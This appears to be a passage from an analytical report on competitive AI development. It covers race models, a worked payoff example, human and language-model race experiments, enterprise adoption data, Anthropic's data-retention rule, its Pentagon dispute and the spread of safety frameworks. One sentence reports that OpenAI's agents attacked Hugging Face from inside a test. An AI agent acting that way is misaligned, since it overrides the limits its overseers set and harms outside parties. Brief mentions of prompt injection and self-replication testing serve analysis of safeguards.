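The Chicago economists find that more firms make the race riskier. A year earlier, one of them, Polborn (2025), had found nearly the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, where two competitors are the worst case and further competitors usually make the race safer.

In Polborn's earlier model, each player chooses how loose to make the restrictions on its own technology. Somewhere there is a threshold of looseness that triggers a catastrophe, but nobody knows where, and a single player crossing it is enough to destroy everyone. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete, and looser restrictions make a player stronger. With looseness *x*, player *i* wins with probability

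*x*ᵢ^α / (*x*₁^α + *x*₂^α + … + *x*ₙ^α).

The number α measures how decisive an advantage is. If α is close to 0, all players have nearly the same chance of winning, and if it is very large, the player with the loosest safety standards almost always wins.

The loosest player alone determines the risk, so a player that is stricter than its loosest rival gains no safety and only reduces its own chance of winning. It therefore relaxes its restrictions until it matches that rival. In equilibrium, all players are equally loose, at a level set by the player that most wants to win. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, because no player gains by being careful alone.

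Polborn works through an example in which winning is worth only a tenth as much as avoiding the catastrophe. His formula gives these chances of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium:

| Number of competitors | Modest advantage (α = 3) | Decisive advantage (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

In this game, more competitors reduce the danger. A small loosening of safety is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, but the player still risks its own life, however many others die. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team with many rivals worries less about its own carelessness because it is less likely to win. The Chicago paper adds a limited budget that more firms have to share as the field grows.

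The models therefore don't show whether Anthropic made the race more dangerous by joining it. In Polborn's model, adding a second developer is harmful because a single developer would take less risk, but adding a fifth could help or hurt, depending on how disasters happen. The models' results are much more consistent on how decisive a lead is, with competitors taking more risks when a small advantage brings a much larger chance of winning. Recursive self-improvement could make leads far more decisive than they have been, which would give developers a reason to become less careful just as their AI systems become more dangerous.

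Polborn's assumption of one shared threshold is also much less favourable to Anthropic than the earlier example of five developers, which assumed independent accidents. In that example, three careful developers cut the total risk by more than half. With a shared threshold, they achieve nothing unless the other two become careful as well. The assumption of independent accidents is probably closer to the truth for accidents caused by one company's mistakes, while a shared threshold would be closer for a flaw that affects all sufficiently powerful AI systems.

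### When customers reward the careful developer

None of these models includes customers who pay extra for safety before the race is over. An example with invented numbers shows when such customers would matter. Two developers compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful or both are fast, each wins half the time. A fast developer beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each fast developer adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

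If both are careful, each can expect 50. If one is fast and the other careful, the chance of disaster is 10%, so the fast one can expect 90% of 80, or 72, and the careful one 90% of 20, or 18. If both are fast, the chance of disaster is 20%, and each can expect 80% of 50, or 40.

If its rival is careful, a developer gets 72 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If its rival is fast, it gets 40 by being fast and 18 by being careful. Being fast is better in both cases, so both developers choose it and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which the players' individual best choices leave both worse off than they could have been.

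A binding promise by one developer to be careful wouldn't help here, because its rival would still prefer 72 to 50. This differs from the Chicago model, where a rival responds to caution by slowing down. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a careful developer mainly reduces the pressure on its rivals or mainly makes it easier for them to win.

Now suppose that customers pay an extra *m* to any careful developer, and that a disaster would wipe out this revenue too. Against a careful rival, being careful is worth 50 + *m*, which is at least as much as being fast once *m* reaches 22. Against a fast rival, being careful is worth 90% of 20 + *m*, which exceeds the 40 from being fast once *m* is more than about 24.4. If *m* is 30, both developers are careful, each can expect 80, and the risk of disaster disappears.

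When *m* is between 22 and 24.4, each developer does best by matching the other. At *m* = 23, each can expect 73 if both are careful and 40 if both are fast, and in either case neither gains by switching alone. A promise can matter here, because if one developer convinces the other that it will be careful, the other does best to be careful too, and the promise is then easy to keep. Amodei's "better equilibrium", in which nobody gains by dropping a good practice, requires a situation like this or a larger reward.

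Customers may instead pay extra for safety only while it sets one developer apart from another. Suppose a careful developer gets the extra 30 only while its rival is fast. It can then expect 90% of 50, or 45, which is better than the 40 it would get by also being fast. The fast rival can expect 72. If the rival became careful too, the extra payment would vanish and it would get 50, so it stays fast.

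| | No payment for care | 30 for every careful developer | 30 only while the rival is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 80 each | 50 each |
| One careful, one fast | 18 and 72 | 45 and 72 | 45 and 72 |
| Both fast | 40 each | 40 each | 40 each |
| Equilibrium | Both fast | Both careful | One careful, one fast |
| Chance of disaster | 20% | 0% | 10% |

A larger payment of this kind would not help. Even if *m* were 1,000, the fast developer would still be choosing between 72 and 50, because it would get none of the payment by becoming careful. A reward for being different can support one careful developer, which halves the risk in this example, but it can't make every developer careful because it disappears when they all are. Anthropic could therefore grow rich by selling safety without giving its rivals any reason to become safer.

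A penalty for carelessness doesn't have this weakness. If every fast developer faced a penalty of slightly more than 22, whether or not there was a disaster, being careful would be the better choice against either kind of rival. A law could impose such a penalty, and so could customers who refused to buy from any careless developer.

The result depends on the numbers in the example, especially the 80%. If a fast developer beat a careful one less than about 56% of the time, both would choose to be careful without any reward for it. The developers in the example also care only about their own winnings. A developer that counted a disaster as a further loss of more than 220, a little over twice the prize, would be careful whatever its rival did. So a developer that sincerely cares about safety can stay careful, but it will lose 80% of the time to a rival that cares only about the prize.

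### People and language models in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play such a race for money. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

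A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, and an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half. Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and then each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

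The winner then risked losing everything it had earned in the race. This risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in each of the other two.

The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. Participants in a 10% group, which was added later, did choose Unsafe significantly more often.

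The higher risk may have made so little difference because even the smallest lead wins the full prize in this game. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and one player always chooses Safe. If the other player does the same, they tie and each earns 59 points. If the other player chooses Unsafe just once, it wins the full prize and faces only a 10% risk of losing its earnings, even in the 90% group, so it can expect about 99 points.

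The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads people to act unsafely, comes from analyses the researchers did not plan in advance. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a participant was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This was barely significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). After participants had chosen Unsafe, however, those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again. The experiment therefore offers only weak evidence that falling behind makes people act unsafely.

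The evidence that people copy each other is stronger. Participants were considerably more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The odds were about 80% higher for someone who was level with the opponent and had just chosen Safe. But the effect was less than half as large, and no longer clearly significant, in an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless from the start. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect those differences.

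The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival. A setback hurt only the winner, so nobody faced the shared catastrophe that makes the theoretical models alarming. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge both limits. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, helped fund their work, but they still reported that their main predictions had failed.

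Both of them also worked on *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models in the same game, in races with two to five players. The models didn't share a strategy, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could repeat the rules correctly but lost track of the race or miscalculated their expected winnings, and relabelling the same choices could change what they did. These results are very weak evidence about AI companies, but they suggest that researchers should check that language models understand the game before using them as substitutes for people in such experiments.

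### What the games leave out

Most of these games assume that a developer can gain safety only by giving up speed, and the reverse. But safety work sometimes improves the product, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did. The games therefore describe strict security or a long delay before release much better than work that makes a programming agent follow instructions. They are most relevant to the catastrophic-risk safeguards that customers are least likely to pay for.

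The race models also usually assume one finish line and one disaster. Frontier developers release new AI models every few months and can learn from smaller accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A company that causes such an accident may lose customers or face new laws long before anyone wins the race. But if the first serious failure were irreversible, developers would learn from it too late, and the race models would be more accurate.

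In a game-theoretic model, a company is a single player with fixed aims, whereas researchers in a real company can object, leave or tell the public what they have seen. Companies can also negotiate and change course repeatedly. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, models leaders that can pause and start again.

The results depend most on how much the winner gains. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether the first to build artificial general intelligence could dominate everyone else. The paper is mainly about countries, but the same doubt applies to companies. If the second developer to reach a capability still has a profitable business, a few weeks' delay for more testing is an ordinary commercial setback.

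Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to treating a rival's decision to race as fixed. In the version of the race that they criticise, each side gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A side that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0. Racing is then the best choice whatever the other side does. They answer that these payoffs leave out much of the risk that racing creates, even for the winner, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race, while cooperation and deterrence can make them less likely to.

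Developers' beliefs about the prize therefore affect how dangerous the race is. A company that tells its staff and investors that the first to automate AI research will win everything is describing a race in which developers risk a great deal by slowing down for safety. Rivals who believe this have more reason to hurry, even if the prize turns out to be much smaller.

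## Do customers pay for safety?

In the last section's invented example, both developers became careful once customers paid any careful developer enough extra. Anthropic's executives say something similar happens in reality, because businesses prefer a supplier they can trust. Businesses do buy a lot from Anthropic, but they may choose Claude because it makes few mistakes, writes good code or is already sold by Amazon. These reasons give a developer little motive to guard against a catastrophe.

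### What business buyers mean by safety

Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Fortune that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to do what they ask without inventing things. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the business software company Salesforce, said clients in finance and health care had pushed Salesforce to work more closely with Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure than its competitors. According to Fortune, independent safety benchmarks supported this view. Salesforce is not a neutral source, because its venture-capital arm had invested in Anthropic.

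Buyers also want to keep their data private and to avoid lawsuits. These demands overlap with catastrophic-risk safeguards to very different degrees.

| What the buyer wants | How the buyer can judge it | Overlap with catastrophic-risk safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Few errors, and obedience to instructions | Trials on its own work | Some, because an agent that keeps to its task is less likely to harm outsiders |
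| Resistance to manipulation | Test attacks and public benchmarks | Large |
| Data protection | Contracts and audits | Mixed, because deleting records also hides misuse |
| Legal cover | Contracts | Very little |

Customers' needs and public safety overlap most in resistance to manipulation. A user who can trick a model into ignoring its rules might obtain a company's secrets or instructions for making a biological weapon, and many of the same defences work against both. AI agents also face prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. When a bank pays for protection against such attacks, it also helps fund some defences that protect the public.

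In 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offered customers legal cover for copyright, promising to defend them if they were sued over the companies' products. These promises reassure buyers' lawyers but don't make the models less dangerous.

Even a buyer that worries about catastrophes has a weak incentive to pay for the most expensive safeguards, such as months of extra tests. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on AI and could pay 5% more, or $50,000, to a developer with stronger safeguards. If those safeguards reduce the expected harm to the world by $1 billion, and the company would have borne 1/100,000 of that harm, they are worth $10,000 to the company. The developer will almost certainly keep its safeguards whether or not this one customer pays, so the company gains much less than $10,000 by paying.

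### Market share, and who measured it

The most widely quoted evidence of Anthropic's success with businesses comes from one of its investors, the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) put Anthropic's share of business use at 32% and OpenAI's at 25%, down from 50% in 2023. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders at start-ups and large companies. If each response counted equally, the margin of error on the seven-point lead would be about 12 points. OpenAI disputed the figures, but Fortune reports that the two companies' own numbers for investors also showed Anthropic narrowly ahead, with $3.1 billion in API revenue against OpenAI's $2.9 billion.

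Only 11% of Menlo's respondents had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing supplier. Total spending had grown from $3.5 billion to $8.4 billion in about six months. Anthropic therefore probably gained more from new projects than from customers who left OpenAI for something safer.

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, has better data because it counts businesses' payments instead of asking for their opinions. It publishes the results itself. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), its index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts any payment for AI during the month, so a $20 subscription has the same weight as a contract for millions.

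Anthropic first passed OpenAI on this measure in April 2026, when 34.4% of the businesses paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* that OpenAI was recovering by August. In October Anthropic's share was 44.8% and OpenAI's was 40.6%, according to Ramp's economist, Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. A year earlier, Anthropic's share had been 16.6% and OpenAI's had been the same 40.6%.

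Most of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI in October. Only 56.8% of businesses in the index paid for any AI that month, but the two companies' shares add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both. That is nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. A company that chose Anthropic on principle, because it wanted a safer supplier, would be unlikely to keep paying OpenAI.

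A small group of buyers also has most of the influence. Kharazian finds that 1% of the businesses in his sample, about 850 of 85,000, provide 80% of the revenue it records for OpenAI and Anthropic, and that most of them are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. SpaceXAI, which competes mainly on scale, was the fastest-growing supplier in October, with its share rising from 4.1% to 6.3% in a month.

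### Coding, price and Amazon

Performance explains more of the individual decisions that Fortune describes. The design company Figma chose Claude for a tool that turns written instructions into working apps because its code was "consistently impressive", but kept using OpenAI and Google for other features. Microsoft found Claude better with spreadsheets and presentations. IBM valued Claude's ability to work with old programming languages such as COBOL. The drug company Novo Nordisk compared several models and built a system around Claude that compiles clinical trial reports in minutes instead of about three months. Of the buyers whose reasons Fortune gives, only Salesforce's clients put security first.

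Most of the spending also appears to be for programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer service for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks customer service is a good candidate for cheaper and faster models, although companies might be expected to pay well for a safe chatbot because one that talks to the public can embarrass them.

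Anthropic's sales strategy and partners helped too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Amazon built Claude into its cloud service, the world's largest, where many companies already kept their data.

Fortune reported in December 2025 that Anthropic's rivals were considerably cheaper, but that most businesses would still pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. IBM's Rob Thomas said that his company's programming tool needed Claude to satisfy users but would probably have been too expensive if built on Claude alone. Businesses that paid extra for Claude were therefore paying at least partly for accuracy, which is a form of product reliability.

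Anthropic can object that nobody can separate safety from performance in this way, because the same research may make an agent both safer and better at programming. This is a fair point about product reliability, so market shares can't measure how much customers pay for safety. A better test would be to change one safeguard on the same model and watch what customers do. Anthropic came close to running that test in June 2026.

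### A safeguard that customers disliked

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month, it said it would keep all prompts to the two models and their answers for 30 days. It wanted to search them for new kinds of cyberattack and promised not to train on them. An attacker can spread an operation over many requests that look harmless one at a time, and without records a developer is unlikely to notice the pattern.

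Many businesses expected zero retention, meaning that their supplier stores nothing. They send AI models contracts, source code and patients' details, and somebody could steal any stored copy or a court could demand it. According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

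Competitors did not follow Anthropic's data retention policy. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that customers remained unhappy even after Anthropic exempted its latest Opus model, and that OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August. On 1 September Anthropic promised a replacement. Jensen said the company had spent hundreds of hours working on it with customers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

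Anthropic began introducing the new system on 23 November. Customers still have to keep the records for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but only the customer can read the suspicious exchange and decide how to respond.

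This works well if a thief has stolen an employee's password, because the customer wants to catch the thief as much as Anthropic does. It works less well if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker would then receive a warning. Anthropic would still know that something was wrong and could presumably question the customer or close the account, but without seeing the evidence.

Anthropic doesn't charge for the new system, and Metz reports that the company expects customers' storage costs to be immaterial. In the cost model from earlier sections, *r* is the customers and goodwill that a developer gains from a safeguard. For the original rule, *r* was negative, since customers wanted Anthropic to remove it and offered nothing for keeping it. But they objected to losing privacy, not to the search for attackers, and a safeguard that didn't expose their data might not have lost Anthropic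 any customers or goodwill.

### Anthropic's slower third quarter

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the second, according to Mowshowitz. Its growth had been faster in the second quarter, when revenue rose to about two and a half times its first-quarter level. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, which implies about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. OpenAI said that its annualised revenue grew more than 70% in the third quarter and that its annualised business revenue doubled, Freedom Bunker reports in *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

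Mowshowitz mentions unpopular models, competition from GPT-6 Astra and the data-retention rule, and claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic discussed the rule in its prospectus. If customers disliked the rule enough to leave, their spending could have fallen quickly, because about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from metered use rather than fixed subscriptions.

The rule doesn't explain the timing very well. Anthropic introduced it in June, but spending on AI tokens by Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July. Total spending then grew only 1.5% across August and September, and spending on Anthropic's tokens fell 13% in September. By then OpenAI was offering zero retention and had begun releasing Astra, and Anthropic had promised to change the rule. Customers who objected to the rule could also switch to Opus without leaving Anthropic, so some of the rule's effect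 would not appear as lost customers.

Anthropic's shortage of compute that quarter may also have limited its sales. The company could estimate the rule's effect by comparing Fable's sales to customers who had previously used zero retention with sales to those who hadn't. Without that comparison, the rule is a plausible cause of some of the slowdown but probably not the main one.

### When a cheaper rival appeared

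Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, about 25% less than Claude Opus 5.5. On Sunday 29 November, users of OpenRouter, which gives developers access to hundreds of models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year. Google's share of the two companies' combined total was 51.5%, up more than ten points in a week, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). About a month earlier, Google's share was only around a quarter, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026).

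A three-point lead on one day is weak evidence, especially when that day is a Sunday. Freedom Bunker reports that Ramp's business customers used only 6.3% of their weekly tokens on Sundays in the third quarter, compared with the 14.3% expected if they used the same amount every day. Hobbyists and small teams may therefore count for more in a Sunday figure than in the market as a whole. The change over a month is better evidence, but OpenRouter's users can switch models by changing a line of code, which a bank with a long contract usually can't do. Zonebourse cites a newer Menlo Ventures estimate that Anthropic receives 55% of businesses' spending on model APIs and Google 9%. Menlo has a stake in Anthropic, but even allowing for that, Google would need much more than one month of gains on OpenRouter to close the gap.

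The customers who did move seem to have wanted a model that was better at coding or cheaper. OpenRouter's head of insights said Neon's performance on complex coding tasks had attracted developers and that price mattered less. But price probably mattered somewhat. Gigazine's *「Gemini 4 Neon」が好調なGoogleがAIモデルへの支出額でAnthropicを抜きOpenRouterで首位に* reports tests by the company Artificial Analysis in which Neon matched Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

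Gigazine also describes one user's analysis of 14 days of use, in which Neon edited code about 30% faster than Opus 5.5 and for less than half the cost, while Opus checked and tested its work more carefully. That user now plans with Neon and finishes with Opus. Someone who works this way pays for more careful work, but only for the part of the job where mistakes would be serious.

Google's own figures also suggest strong demand. According to Kapila's *Elon Musk praises Google Gemini 4 Neon*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Neon had processed 100 trillion tokens through the company's APIs in two weeks, faster than any of its earlier models. But Google sells reliability too, so this demand doesn't mean that customers gave up safety to save money. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* advertises the model's lowest fabrication rate yet in internal tests and its ability to take corrections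 in the middle of a task. A buyer who compares the two companies on errors and obedience may see no loss of safety in choosing Google, even if their safeguards against catastrophe differ.

### A government customer that wanted fewer restrictions

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, declined to pay for some of Anthropic's restrictions and demanded their removal. It had begun using Claude in March 2025 and had given Anthropic a two-year, $200 million contract that July. Anthropic was also the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

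In September 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, but never reached an agreement, UA.News reports in *Anthropic seeks rehearing in Pentagon supply chain risk case*. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on the mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human decision.

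Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) bases the following account on the court's opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave him until the 27th to accept the term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Hegseth and President Trump announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain.

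OpenAI announced within hours that it would provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use, including surveillance of American citizens. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of some work, but the government still had a frontier model to use.

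On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" in his department's systems, a label that officials normally reserve for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered that Anthropic's products be removed within 180 days. It also prohibited military contractors from using the products in work for the department.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. One applies to an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* reports that Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the designation under that law in March, after calling the government's theory "Orwellian". In August she struck down the designation, finding that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not committing sabotage and that the government had violated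 the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The other law is broader and covers "any person" who might sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld this designation two to one. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motives did not matter. Judge Henderson disagreed, because the words around "manipulate" describe hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the government could now punish any contractor whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

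Under the majority's reading, a safeguard inside a model could be a legal reason to exclude its developer. According to National Law Review, that reading could also cover ordinary features, such as a software company's ability to send updates or cut off a customer who hasn't paid.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse it (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation was still in force two days later, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development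 and battlefield management, which is much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

The Pentagon objected to the restrictions on Anthropic's models, not to their quality, and a buyer who wants a model without restrictions sees a refusal as a defect. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays CNBC's report that the military used the models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael praised Mythos for finding and repairing weaknesses in software, although he said in November that the military no longer used Claude for "war activities".

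### What the dispute cost and what it earned

Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, since the full $200 million was slightly more than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was potentially much more expensive. A company that builds aircraft for the military may not know whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and National Law Review expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

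Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The company had a legal interest in making this estimate large. But in April the appeals court accepted evidence that agencies had ended contracts and business customers had left, though it declined to suspend the designation. Other customers more than replaced those Anthropic lost, and the share of businesses in Ramp's index that paid the company rose by about ten points between April and October. The judges who upheld the designation in September also noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

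Many people liked Anthropic's refusal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the following days, and Axios suggested that choosing competitive power over safety might not win over consumers. But Claude is free to download, and the dispute had given Anthropic several days of publicity. The downloads are therefore better evidence that people approved of the restrictions than that anyone would pay for them. The public also knew about these restrictions because the President attacked them, whereas a developer that improves its weight security gets no such attention.

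Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the government's attitude towards the company could damage its relationships with commercial customers and partners (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company thought it could suffer "significant reputational harm" even if it won in court. Customers might delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

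The prospectus also mentions that the Commerce Department restricted exports of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to ensure it complied, and restored them after the government lifted the restrictions. Businesses learned that a government decision could suddenly take away a product they relied on. A buyer that values reliability might therefore avoid a developer that often argues with the government, even if it agrees with the developer about safety.

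How far this risk extends depends on why the government acted. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. If so, any developer that criticises the administration's AI policy could face similar treatment. The appeals court concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, noting that the department had kept seeking the company's business through years of Anthropic's public warnings about AI. If the appeals court is right, a developer can campaign for safety without being punished, but may lose government business when it refuses to drop a safeguard.

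## Do rivals copy safety practices, and does competition or law make them?

If few customers pay for protection against catastrophe, a developer needs another reason to provide it. By June 2026, five of the nine developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had published safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, and the other four may have followed in a race to the top, or because governments had been asking for such documents from the beginning. Each of the four published its framework around the time of an international summit.

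### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the first international summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park in early November. A week before the summit, OpenAI announced a "preparedness" team to study catastrophic risks. It published the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, 90 days after Anthropic's policy. According to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αναζητά νέο Επικεφαλής Ετοιμότητας*, OpenAI moved the team's head to other work less than a year after announcing the team, and in December 2025 it was looking for a new head.

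Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the next summit, in Seoul. There, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris meeting, and xAI released a draft the same month. xAI said it would finish the document within three months but took six.

These dates suggest that government pressure mattered, though a company that would have acted anyway may save its announcement for a summit. Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates are better evidence, because both signed the Seoul commitments and published frameworks even though they hardly compete with Anthropic. But nobody enforced the commitments. The French developer Mistral and China's Z.ai signed them too, and neither had published a framework 16 months after the deadline.

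### What rivals copied and what they left out

The frameworks all tie safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic called its levels AI Safety Levels, after laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI's first framework rated several kinds of risk from low to critical, and Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels". All three companies checked whether models could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act dangerously on their own.

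Other organisations were already testing models for dangerous capabilities and publishing reports on the risks before Anthropic released its policy. OpenAI's report on the risks of GPT-4 came out in March 2023, six months before the policy, and described an experiment in which the organisation now called METR checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. METR had also tested Claude. Anthropic's main addition was a rule about what a developer must do when a test finds something dangerous.

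Rivals copied that rule less faithfully than they copied the tests. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that developers rarely express thresholds as numbers, so outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed one. xAI did use numbers, but one of its targets was for a model to lie on fewer than half the questions in an honesty benchmark. The reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked a breach to the decision to release a model.

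The frameworks are also weak on who can stop a release. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the agreement of senior executives. Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. It gives one officer responsibility for the policy and provides for outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

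METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The report relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic for having no independent audit, and found that almost no developer obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

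No developer had run a human uplift trial on the model the index examined. Such a trial compares what people can do with and without an AI system's help, for example in a laboratory, so it measures the danger more directly than a quiz does. The reviewers also found that developers paid too little attention to the risks of using new models internally. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished after its staff had been using the model widely. A month after the index stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a test, which showed how serious neglecting the risks of internal use could be.

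Safety practices spread most widely when a developer could carry them out and interpret them by itself, and much less when they gave an outsider a say or might delay a valuable model. By July 2026, four developers, including Anthropic, had even weakened earlier promises to pause.

### Why the frameworks look alike

Dubach points out that OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks may resemble Anthropic's because all three companies faced similar regulatory pressure. Their researchers also shared ideas. In May 2023, four months before Anthropic published its policy, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* proposed that developers test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to guide training and release. Its co-authors included people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. METR was developing the idea of responsible scaling in the same year, and its founder, like Anthropic's founders,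 had worked at OpenAI.

Shared ideas and government pressure explain the early frameworks better than Anthropic's sales do. If developers had mainly been imitating a successful rival, more of them should have published frameworks as Anthropic became more successful. But OpenAI published its framework in 2023, when Anthropic's revenue was about $100 million, according to Dubach, and Google DeepMind followed five months later. Anthropic grew enormously in 2025 and 2026, yet Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published frameworks by June 2026. These four have fewer customers in common with Anthropic than OpenAI does, so the comparison isn't perfect.

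However, Amodei cites pressure from rivals' own employees as well as sales. That pressure fits OpenAI's quick response and could have arisen while Anthropic was still small.

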